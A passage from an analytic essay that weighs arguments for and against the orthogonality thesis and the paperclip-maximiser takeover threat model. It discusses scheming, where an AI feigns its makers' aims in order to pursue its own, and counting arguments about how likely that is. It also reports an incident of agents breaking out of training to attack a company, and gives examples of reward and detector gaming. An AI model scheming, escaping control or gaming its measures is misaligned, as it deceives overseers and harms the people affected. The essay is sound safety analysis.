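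Very simple minds cannot have very complicated goals, because an agent needs enough memory to store its goal and enough processing power to connect the goal to its decisions. Bostrom calls all of these constraints weak. Lincoln Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, replies that at least two of them seem strong. (This is not the Michael Cannon who wrote with Müller.) Even if the constraint on simple minds is strong, it does not undermine P2, because the paperclip maximiser is a highly intelligent mind with a simple goal.

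A commenter on the Arbital entry objects to the thesis using circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders of the thesis say that these don't count as goals. The commenter suspects that a better understanding of intelligence would rule out other goals in the same way. If "any goal" ends up meaning any goal that a powerful agent can have, the thesis becomes true by definition and therefore uninformative.

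These defects are a fair reason not to treat the thesis as a law about all goals, but the paperclip goal has none of them. An agent can estimate the number of paperclips, the goal doesn't mention the agent's mind, and more paperclips always rank above fewer, so the preferences cannot be circular.

### Could a general intelligence fail to question its goal?

The planner in the worked example would not satisfy Müller and Cannon, because it has only instrumental intelligence. They accept the standard argument's premise about superintelligence if "intelligence" means general intelligence, and its premise about goals if the word means instrumental intelligence. They then test whether either meaning could work in both premises.

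If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and act on the revised ones. A person brought up to count grains of sand could later decide that it isn't worth doing. Müller and Cannon see four ways to deny that a superintelligence would do the same: it could be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect but not do so, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They find all four hard to reconcile with what humans do.

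If both premises mean instrumental intelligence, the danger becomes doubtful. Müller and Cannon compare an agent with only this kind of intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An AI would need the general's breadth to threaten humanity, which again raises the doubt about its goals.

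They list fourteen thoughts that their imagined Go program might have. In the standard story, the program can have only four of them, such as robbing a bank to bribe its opponent or killing all humans to improve its chances. The ten it can't have include the thoughts that keeping a promise is better than breaking it and that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that "denies" is ambiguous here. The program can consider every item on the list without concluding that it is true. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. The claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, is also false for a program that values only its wins at Go. "Everything else" includes the number of wins, so the killing has a utility of exactly zero, and the program would reject the claim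 because it reasons well.

Häggström also considers the four ways out. A superintelligence that could not reflect on its goals would not be a superintelligence, and an agent that revised its goals without acting on them would not have revised them, since an agent's goal is whatever it acts towards. How often a superintelligence would reflect on a final goal is an open question, but it would rarely change that goal, because it would judge any replacement by the goal it already has. P3 depends on this mechanism.

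These arguments leave open the possibility that reflection could change a final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström answered that an AI that switched for this reason never had paperclips as its final goal. As he admits, this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that such stable final goals are possible. It would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel moved to obey.

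The human evidence is also weaker than Müller and Cannon suggest. They observe that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another and they have to decide which matters more. An agent with only one final goal would never face that conflict, so human reflection may be poor evidence of how it would behave.

Häggström credits Armstrong with a suggestion that allows for positions between the two sides. Suppose an agent's goal can change over time until it reaches a stable one. If nearly every goal is stable, the orthogonality thesis holds. If only morality is stable, Müller and Cannon's hopes are justified. If a moderate number of goals are stable, someone would have to show that making paperclips is one of them.

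### From possible goals to probable ones

Many people who accept the possibility version then argue that a bad outcome is likely, because far more possible goals would be bad for humans than good. An analogy with planets makes this seem plausible. Nobody has seen the surface of the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way, but we can be confident that its continents don't match the Earth's, because continents can be arranged in so many other ways. On this view, expecting an AI to have human-friendly goals is like expecting to find Africa on that planet.

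But nobody is trying to put Africa there, whereas AI developers are trying to give their systems particular goals. They may fail, but the goals a system ends up with will depend on how training works as well as on how many goals are possible. Even for planets, a good theory of how continents form would be a better guide to their layout than a count of possible maps.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) shows that counting possible goals can be badly misleading. It criticizes an argument by Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. The argument is that very many goals could lead an AI to scheme, while only fairly specific ones would lead it to behave well without deception, so, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

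Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign an answer to every pair. Networks trained on only 992 problems do learn to add, even though almost all of the assignments that fit those problems are wrong nearly everywhere else. Someone reasoning from the count alone would wrongly expect the networks to fail on new problems.

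Researchers led by Tom Goldstein showed that bad networks are possible by deliberately training some that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that training doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the data, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

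They also doubt that trained systems resemble the planner in the worked example, which has a separate slot for the goal. Keeping such a slot means retaining knowledge and skills that the current goal doesn't need, and training the whole network for its task is generally more efficient. If so, the fact that a utility function is easy to swap on paper is little guide to what training produces.

Critics of the essay answered that a sensible count gives more weight to simpler possibilities. In a program with room for 100 bits, a goal that takes 20 bits to write down leaves the other 80 free, so 2^80 programs have that goal. A goal that takes 60 bits leaves only 40 free, so 2^40 programs have it, about a trillion times fewer. This count correctly favours addition over wrong answers, because the rule for adding is much shorter than a huge table of mistakes. Its defenders say that it still favours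 goals that people wouldn't want. They add that an AI that understood its own training could have almost any goal and still give the right answers, since doing so would keep it safe until later.

This version also suits the paperclip maximiser better, because a count weighted by simplicity favours simple goals, whereas an equal count makes paperclips as improbable as any other particular goal. But simplicity depends on the language of description. "Paperclip" is one word in English, while a description of a paperclip in terms of atoms would be very long. Nobody knows which goals have short descriptions in the terms a neural network uses. Belrose and Pope similarly argue that "simplicity" is too ambiguous to determine what training will favour.

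*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) traces the trouble to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line joining two points on the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random. It is 1/2 if you choose a random radius and then a random point on it where the line crosses at a right angle, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the line. Similarly, the share of goals that are friendly depends on how you list the goals.

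One commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any list of goals not rigged in their favour. The essay's author replied that, of all the DNA strings that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a minute fraction would give it legs, yet legs evolve easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, which is more than Belrose and Pope accept, but gives it less weight the further the count is from how people actually train AI.

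The possibility version is still useful to developers who want a system to care about human welfare or be averse to power. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out, training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have either attitude.

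## Moral knowledge and moral motivation in a superintelligent system

Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis partly so that people who believe a superintelligence would work out what is right would have to argue for that view instead of assuming it. Their argument has three premises.

- Realism: there are moral truths, and they don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
- Discovery: a sufficiently intelligent system would find them.
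- Motivation: anyone who grasps a moral truth has some motive to act on it.

Together, these claims seem to rule out P2, the premise that a superintelligence can have a simple final goal with no moral content. The machine might start with such a goal, but it would drop it once it gained moral knowledge.

### Who denies which premise

A moral realist thinks "torturing people for fun is wrong" is true in much the way "17 is a prime number" is true, and would still be true if everyone came to deny it. Some anti-realists think moral statements express attitudes, while others think morality varies with culture or that all moral claims are false. If anti-realists are right, a superintelligence could learn everything about human moral opinion, but there would be no further moral facts for it to find.

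*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them. On this view, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. The paper also points out that people can break moral laws but not physical ones, and that praise and blame make sense only for this reason. This is a problem for the wider argument, because a being that can break a moral law may know the law and break it anyway.

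Moral sceptics deny the discovery premise because they think nobody can know moral truths, even if there are some. A realist might also doubt that intelligence is enough to discover them. Reasoning makes a person's beliefs fit together better, but many sets of moral beliefs may fit together equally well, and a brilliant thinker who starts from bad convictions could end up with a more consistent version of them. Supporters of the objection reply that a superintelligence would have to know other truths that nobody observes directly, such as those of calculus and the fact that no bachelor is married, and perhaps the same ability would let it know moral truths. The comparison is reasonable, but false mathematics eventually leads to contradictions, and it isn't clear that false morality does. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of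 a thoroughly coherent Caligula who tries to maximise suffering.

The motivation premise is a form of motivational internalism. In the strong version in Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, someone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has a motive to do it. Externalists think the motive comes from something other than the judgement, such as a separate desire to be good, so a person without that desire could make the judgement and have no motive to act on it.

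Realism and internalism both have plenty of support among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of them accepted or leaned towards realism, while 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. If realism and internalism were independent, about 27% of specialists would hold both. The real share is probably lower because, according to Dung, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

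### The Kantian option

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, contrasts Hume's view that a perfectly rational system could want anything with Kant's view that some values are more rational than others. Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If he was right, and if more intelligent systems are also more rational, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting systems would presumably be benign. They might also reject the values their designers gave them, which would make them harder to control.

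Chalmers sees several ways to resist the Kantian argument that a more intelligent system would be more rational and therefore more moral. Greater intelligence might not bring greater rationality. Kant's kind of rationality might already include morality, in which case a system could be superb at science and planning without being rational in that sense. Intelligence might also affect values without making them more moral, or Kant could be wrong. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that values are independent of intelligence, but notes that discussions of AI tend to assume a design that keeps values separate from reasoning. Limited systems can work that way, but it isn't obvious that all AIs will, or that such a design is an effective route to AI.

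Some people think that intelligence shapes values without making them moral. In Shapira's 2026 podcast episode *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, the guest, who writes as Lumpenspace, predicts that no superintelligence will fill the universe with paperclips, because doing so is boring. Lumpenspace expects more intelligent minds to want more intelligence, but denies that intelligence tends to make them moral. If this is right, P2 might be false and people would be no safer, since a machine whose only goal was more intelligence could have as much use for the Earth's matter as one whose goal was paperclips.

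Supporters of the Kantian option often cite Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and argue that preferring paperclips to happiness would be irrational in the same way. But Parfit's man has no false beliefs. He knows that an operation on a Tuesday will hurt and that Tuesday is an arbitrary label, so it isn't clear what he would learn if he were more intelligent.

Petersen uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the case to argue that the man would fail even at ordinary planning. Street's character Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified and cancel when Tuesday comes, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her to the appointment. This makes her look more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. A paperclip maximiser has no such conflict, because it values paperclips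 equally on Monday and Tuesday.

### Petersen's superethical machine

Petersen uses assumptions that Bostrom already accepts to argue that a superintelligence would probably be ethical. He first points out that most goals are vague. The goal of maximising paperclips, for example, doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long and can't hold any paper. Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance but not all, so the machine would have to learn the rest of its final goal.

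People seem able to learn final goals. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, most readers think his new goal is better, not just different. But it is hard to see how any agent could do this. If it changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. A change made for no reason is arbitrary, so the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes that an agent can adjust its beliefs and the possible versions of its goal until they all fit together. Coherence can guide the agent but is too formal to be a goal itself.

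Petersen then extends coherence to other agents. A plan relies on the planner's future versions to carry it out. Software can copy and redesign itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a descendant that shares its aim. Petersen uses Bostrom's term "teleological thread" for such a series of agents and argues that the thread also runs back to the human designers, who wanted paperclips that people could use, so the machine would learn to want those too.

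A mad scientist might have built the machine to take revenge on a former boss. But her goals, like the machine's, grew out of other people's, so the machine could not sharply separate her goals from theirs. It would end up reconciling everyone's goals to work out its own, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The backward step, from the machine's goal to its designers' intentions, is the hardest to accept. A woman can know what career her parents hoped she would choose and pick another without being inconsistent. A machine could likewise treat its designers' intentions as merely a fact about its history. Those intentions would guide it only if its way of filling in its goal already gave them weight, which the designers would have to arrange. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) still lists as unsolved the problem of how a system could learn its final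 values.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, but made an exception for simple goals that a machine doesn't need to learn. Engineers might specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size. If the goal of making as many of these paperclips as possible were enough to produce a superintelligence, Petersen wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble". P2 is about this kind of goal, so even if Petersen's argument succeeds, it doesn't refute P2.

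### Knowing what is right and not caring

Dung accepts all three premises for the sake of argument but denies that they protect anyone. Dung points to the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well but has no inclination to act on it. An example would be a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives other people good advice but feels no pull to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples.

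Internalists don't usually deny that such people exist, but they do deny that the professor sincerely judges lying to be wrong. On one account, the professor uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Internalism is also compatible with a superintelligence that states that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine wasn't making a genuine moral judgement, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting".

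"Grasping" a moral truth can mean being able to answer moral questions correctly. A superintelligence could probably do this, but it might not care about the answers. Grasping can also mean making a judgement that by definition brings a motive with it, but nobody has shown that intelligence produces such judgements.

A small calculation makes the gap clearer. Suppose a planner's utility function is

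U = N − kW

where N is the number of paperclips in millions, W is how wrong the plan is on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is how much the planner cares about wrongness. Plan A makes 10 million paperclips and is as wrong as a plan can be, so W = 1. Plan B makes 9 million and harms nobody, so W = 0.

| How much the planner cares | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 10 | 9 | A |
| k = 0.5 | 9.5 | 9 | A |
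| k = 2 | 8 | 9 | B |

Studying ethics would improve the planner's estimate of W but would not change k. The middle row shows that a moral motive may also be too weak to matter. Many internalists accept that other motives can outweigh a moral one, or claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

A Kantian would object that k, the weight a system gives its moral beliefs when choosing actions, can't be set freely because reason itself requires a high value. But Dung argues that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a mind needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Calling a planner with k = 0 irrational doesn't show this if it plans as well as planners with a higher k.

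Dung discusses a suggestion of roughly the right kind from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, so it might be hard to remove the second ability without damaging the first. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung replies that this would give a machine moral understanding but not moral motivation. The reply works only if "respond" means noticing ethically important facts and doesn't include acting on them. Even if it does include acting on them, Railton claims only that amoral superintelligence is unlikely, which counts more against P6, the premise about what present methods can produce, than against P2.

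Philosophers who take moral AI seriously also treat understanding and motivation as separate. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, lists three capacities an AI would need to have an ethics of its own: working out moral principles, intending to follow them, and revising them when they conflict. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI without feelings could in principle have a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. They don't expect either capacity to emerge spontaneously in future models and think developers would most likely have to design for it.

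### Understanding what people want

People also often object that a superintelligence would know its makers meant "make paperclips without killing anyone." It probably would, and language models already understand a good deal about what people mean. But this knowledge affects the machine's choices only if doing what its makers meant is part of its goal or helps to achieve that goal.

An obvious remedy is to tell the machine to do what people mean. But its makers have to give it this goal while it is still too limited to explain fully what they mean, because a finished superintelligence will judge any correction by the goal it already has. It might be able to describe its makers' mistake perfectly and have no reason to fix it. This problem is greatest if programmers write the goal by hand, and should be smaller if a system learns what human words mean before its developers train it to act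 on them.

### Three meanings of "no moral content"

In P2, the phrase "no moral content" describes only the goal. It means that nothing in the goal refers to right and wrong or to anyone's welfare. The phrase could also describe a system that can't understand morality, or an outcome that contains nothing of value.

Pope Leo XIV made a claim of the second kind in the 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, writing that AI systems "do not judge good and evil" and don't understand what they produce (quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness!*). If this were true of every future system, it would count slightly against the threat model. A machine that couldn't understand morality would be worse at predicting people, winning their trust or deceiving them, so the paperclip maximiser is more dangerous if it understands morality very well.

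P5 requires only that humanity loses power, so it doesn't depend on how good the resulting world would be. People can disagree about the value of a world run by machines and still agree that humans might not be in it. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a superintelligence would leave a lifeless world, but they allow a small chance that conscious AIs would kill everyone and then build a magnificent civilisation of their own. Shapira's guest puts the chance that AI leaves nothing of value in the universe close to zero, but the chance that it leaves no biological humans at perhaps 30%.

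It is not always clear whether a goal has moral content. If a paperclip counts only when someone could use it, the goal requires people with paper to clip. Petersen notes that a machine with this goal would be considerably less threatening.

### Consciousness and wanting

Some critics think it is a mistake to talk about a machine's goals, because only a conscious being can want anything. The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu argued in The Hinternet that Yudkowsky and Soares predict AI systems will develop malign intentions, then avoid this problem by insisting that it doesn't matter whether the systems have any intentions. In their book, they answer the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win with "That's between you and your dictionary." Smith-Ruiu replies that it "matters predictively" whether an AI becomes conscious and whether it wants anything.

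The word "malign" doesn't fit the paperclip maximiser, but it is still unclear whether the machine could want anything. *Machine wanting* (2013) argues that wants are physical things or events, not propositions, so no chain of pure logic can end in a want, and a machine that ran on pure logic would never have one. The paper also describes a physical structure that it claims all goal-directed systems share, so a machine with that structure might be able to want things.

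Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in a less demanding sense. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, another supplement to their book, an AI wants an outcome if it reliably steers towards that outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. Lawfare quotes the book's description of Stockfish as defending its pieces, laying traps and taking advantage of openings.

An amateur can't predict most of Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does. But the amateur can predict that Stockfish will probably win, and that it will take an undefended queen unless the capture would lose more than it gains. These predictions rely on Stockfish's aim and skill, and would be the same whether or not it felt anything.

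People also credit machines with skill without first deciding whether the machines are conscious. Lu recalls that observers attributed Deep Blue's 1997 victory over world chess champion Garry Kasparov to brute-force search. When AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, professionals studied its moves and many said that it understood the game more deeply than they did, although it only chose whichever move it calculated was most likely to win.

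Consciousness could still matter to prediction if planning well across the whole world required it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it may be part of how humans reflect on their own thinking, but doubt it is the only way to do so. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* they compare consciousness to blood, which a human arm needs but a robot arm doesn't. The neuroscientific evidence can't settle this yet, but Schneider, in *Don't mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, also thinks a brilliant superintelligence could be "experientially empty".

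A lack of consciousness might make the machine more dangerous. A blog post published by Oxford University Press (2015) argues that if reason does lead minds towards shared values, it may do so only for agents with conscious goals and plans. A narrow-minded machine could still be extremely good at achieving the goal it was built for, and moral argument might have no effect on it.

The chess comparison has limits. When Shapira used it, Lumpenspace replied that a mouse might model a human as an agent that will win at taking cheese. The mouse would be right to expect skill but wrong about the human's aim. Anyone can learn Stockfish's aim from the rules of chess, but nobody can look up the aim of a future superintelligence.

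Stockfish also does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board, because it plans brilliantly about chess positions but has no goals for the room it is in. *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* raises a related doubt about a system that can work out which action would produce the most X. The system might answer just as well about Y, and so not want either, even in the thin sense. Such a system could be superintelligent, as P1 requires, without having the final goal that P2 describes. To turn it into a maximiser, someone would have to connect it to a program that always asks about X, carries out the answer and checks the result. None of those steps obviously requires consciousness.

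## What a simple goal is, and whether a general intelligence could have only one

"Maximise paperclips" is two words long, and nearly everyone in the dispute calls it a simple goal. But a goal can be simple in four ways:

- It is short to state.
- It is single, so the agent wants nothing else for its own sake.
- It has no upper limit, so nobody has to say when the agent should stop.
- It is easy to specify in the machine's own model of the world, so the machine can work out how well any situation meets the goal.

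| Goal | Short to state? | Single? | No upper limit? | Easy to specify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise paperclips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make 1,000 paperclips | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Win this game of chess | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for a program that represents only the board |
| Find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keep everyone happy and free | Yes | No | Arguably | No |

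The paperclip goal fails only the last test. A machine receives numbers from cameras and other sensors, and it needs some way to turn them into a count of paperclips. If engineers build a detector and tell the machine to maximise the detector's output, the machine may do best by holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera. If they try to define paperclips as objects in the world, they have to answer questions like Petersen's about whether staples count as paperclips.

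Other short goals have the same problem. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* recalls Yudkowsky's response to a proposal that future AI should maximise human happiness. He argued that a machine that measured happiness by counting smiling faces could do best by filling the universe with molecular smileys. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) imagine a household robot that cooks the family pet because it has correctly worked out that the animal is nutritious but has not been told what it means to the family.

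A goal that is short in English may therefore be hard to install on purpose. This matters for P6, the premise that present methods can produce such a system, because engineers who tried to build a paperclip maximiser would probably get a machine that maximised something else. P2 is unaffected, since it requires only that a superintelligent system could have such a goal.

### When the machine's picture of matter changes

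A definition that works today may fail once the machine learns more physics. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named this problem. An ontology here is the set of things that exist in the machine's model of the world. Suppose a machine's model treats atoms as the smallest pieces of matter, and engineers define a paperclip as a certain arrangement of iron atoms. The machine later finds a better theory, in which the basic things are fields that spread through space. Its goal now refers to objects that don't appear in its model, so it can't score any of its plans.

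A self-improving machine is especially likely to face this crisis because it keeps improving its model of the world. De Blanc suggests that the machine could translate its goal into the new model by matching states in the old and new models that respond similarly to its actions.

For example, suppose the old model has two states for a piece of wire: straight, which is worth 0, and clip, which is worth 1. Bending turns straight wire into a clip and leaves a clip unchanged. The new model has three states, X, Y and Z. Bending turns X into Y and leaves Y unchanged, so X matches straight wire and Y matches a clip. Z behaves partly like straight wire and partly like a clip. If the best match maps Z to a clip with probability 0.4, then Z is worth 0.4.

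A weakness of the method is that two translations may fit equally well but give the machine different goals. The old goal doesn't determine which is right, because its makers wrote it before anyone had thought of Z.

People have kept their goals through similar changes. Cooks wanted hot soup long before physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules, and they still wanted it afterwards. Most everyday objects remain recognisable after a change of theory, so a machine could probably still identify ordinary paperclips. But a maximiser looks beyond ordinary paperclips for whatever takes the fewest resources to make and still counts as one. The old and new definitions are most likely to differ on things that nobody had in mind when writing the first one. The machine would therefore probably keep working but make something odd, like Yudkowsky's squiggles.

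Goals that people would like an AI to have face this problem too. A machine that cared about human welfare would have to decide whether a copied or simulated mind is a person. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* counts retranslating "paperclip" as a handicap for the maximiser, but an AI that cared about human welfare would have at least as much retranslating to do.

### Would a single-minded machine be too broken to be dangerous?

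In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore criticizes a scenario in which engineers tell an AI to make people happy and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. The AI knows that people are begging it to stop and that this isn't what anyone means by happiness. It goes ahead because its code equates happiness with dopamine and it assumes its own reasoning is always correct. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

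Loosemore objects that a machine which trusted one conclusion over everything else it knew would make the same mistake when reasoning about bridges, viruses and military plans. Its makers would notice long before it could outwit them, and it would be too unreliable to outwit them anyway.

Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier version of this argument in *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care* (2013). The protests should change the mind of a machine that is trying to find out what "happy" means. But if a machine's goal is simply a high level of dopamine, the protests don't conflict with anything it believes, so it can reason about bridges and viruses as well as a machine with better goals can.

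Loosemore's argument is stronger against a machine that holds its goal as it holds other concepts, so that everything it knows can correct the goal. Loosemore favours such designs, in which a very large number of weak constraints together settle each decision. Language models are closer to this than to a planner that stores its goal separately. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* imagines asking a language model to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, and argues that it would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. The paper puts the probability at zero, which is too strong for systems that choose their words partly at random. But it is right that current models seldom take a crude instruction literally. This makes Wiener's bottle-factory mistake less likely, though it is less reassuring about a system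 that has learned an unintended goal.

### Pinker on monomaniacal machines

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) calls most scenarios of AI doom preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20% or more, had challenged Pinker to a public debate.

Pinker gives his reason in a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*. He writes that a system that "monomaniacally pursued one goal" while oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and give it power. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argues at greater length that the scenario refutes itself. It requires people gifted enough to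 design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to hand it the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary blunders about what people want. Pinker writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", so engineers could not forget to add it.

Pinker's other claims in the same extract make this last point hard to defend. He argues that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He therefore thinks a designed AI could be like the shmoos, creatures in an American comic strip who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry humans. If a clever creature with that one overriding aim makes sense, so does a clever machine whose one overriding aim is to make paperclips. Pinker could reply that an intelligent agent can have any goals as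 long as it has several, but he would need a separate argument for that.

A machine with one final goal would have many instrumental goals, and these would often conflict. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can spend the next hour either looking for better ore or building a flood wall. The ore would add 400 paperclips. Without the wall, there is a 6% chance that a flood will destroy 10,000 paperclips, and the wall would cut that chance to 1%. The wall therefore saves 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 paperclips on average, so the machine builds it. It might settle thousands of such conflicts a day, such as whether to keep a promise to a supplier or whether to study geology or human psychology. It could seem to have as many interests as a large company, although it would give up any of them for more paperclips. Pinker is right that intelligence includes the ability to balance competing aims, but those aims don't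 all have to be final goals.

Pinker's other point, that nobody would build such a machine and give it power, concerns P6 and deserves more weight. Testing should catch a system that is openly indifferent to everything but its task. But Pinker has become less confident that developers will be careful. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, he admits in the open letter that he did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly, and he lists poorly constrained AI agents among the risks he takes seriously.

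An incident in July 2026 also suggests that developers can unintentionally produce a limited kind of single-mindedness. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* recounts how OpenAI's agents broke out of their training environment and attacked the technology firm Hugging Face. It quotes the journalist Fareed Zakaria, who attributes this to a hard cybersecurity problem that the agents had to solve and to training that rewarded persistence and resourcefulness. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, these agents had a task with an end, which their developers had set. But they pursued it intelligently and at the expense of other things that their developers cared about.

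Pinker also holds that intelligence is not a single quantity, which bears on P1. Alexander disputes this view in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker's charge that the scenario confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate bears on P4.

### The frame problem

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* implies that a machine could not derive all its subgoals from one final goal, because the calculation is impossible. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside chess there is no limit to what might happen next. An agent that tried to consider everything before acting would never act. AI researchers call this the frame problem.

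Heylighen argues that animals don't have to consider everything because they have many separate values, such as hunger, fear and curiosity, and each directs attention to something that has mattered in the past. These values often conflict, which also keeps any one of them from going to extremes. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would lack these filters. If it set out to remove every obstacle, it would have to plan for hurricanes, rust, termites, computer viruses and nesting birds, and for the ways its solutions interfered with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust, and replacing metal with concrete brings concrete rot. Heylighen concludes that forcing a system to maximise one thing would make it less intelligent, even at reaching that goal.

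Chess is an awkward example for this argument, because Stockfish's only aim is to win, yet it beats every human without examining anything like 10^88 sequences. It uses rough measures of a good position, such as having more pieces and a safer king. These are the kind of filters Heylighen describes, yet Stockfish will sacrifice its queen if that wins the game. So a capable planner needs filters, but it doesn't need to value them for their own sake. A maximiser also doesn't have to remove every obstacle. Under the expected-utility rule, it has reason to deal with an obstacle only when doing so yields more than the same effort would yield elsewhere, and nesting birds may never be worth the effort.

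Stockfish only plays chess, though, so Heylighen could fairly ask for an example from the open world. The best example is evolution, which supports Heylighen more than the defenders of the threat model. Natural selection favours only what helps organisms leave descendants, yet it produced people who love music and friendship and who often use contraception. Motives that once served reproduction became goals in their own right. If AI training resembles evolution in this way, a system trained on a single score could end up with many final goals, none of them the score. That would count against P6 for a single simple goal, but it would not show that a mind with one goal is impossible.

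Sarma and Hay describe a weaker connection between goals and abilities. They accept the orthogonality thesis but add that it is "not a free orthogonality", because a goal limits which abilities are useful. A system for finding a family's most memorable photographs needs computer vision but not computer algebra. This barely weakens the paperclip maximiser example, since turning a planet into paperclips requires almost every ability there is.

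### Open-ended intelligence

In *Open-Ended Intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas reject the threat model's definition of intelligence as an agent's skill at a problem or goal fixed in advance. They use the word for a process of self-organisation in which the agent itself forms, along with its boundaries and aims. On this view, an agent whose goal could never develop would lack much of what makes a mind intelligent.

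In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel applied their idea to the threat model. He argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat intelligent systems as machines for maximising a reward, and then mistake the dangers of that design for dangers of AI in general. If general intelligence is open-ended, as human intelligence seems to be, he thinks the future is uncertain but not especially ominous. He accepts that the arguments for catastrophe have some logical basis, but objects that people present a possible outcome as if they had shown it to be likely.

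If a system can plan, persuade and engineer better than any human, people have reason to fear it whether or not Weinbaum and Veitas would call it intelligent. The useful part of their argument is the empirical claim behind their definition of intelligence, that nobody can build a system with such abilities unless its goals also develop. Human minds fit this claim, but they are only one example, and evolution had no way to hold a goal fixed even if that would have worked. An open-ended system might not be any safer, since its makers could not predict what goals it would develop.

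### Does competence push an agent towards one utility function?

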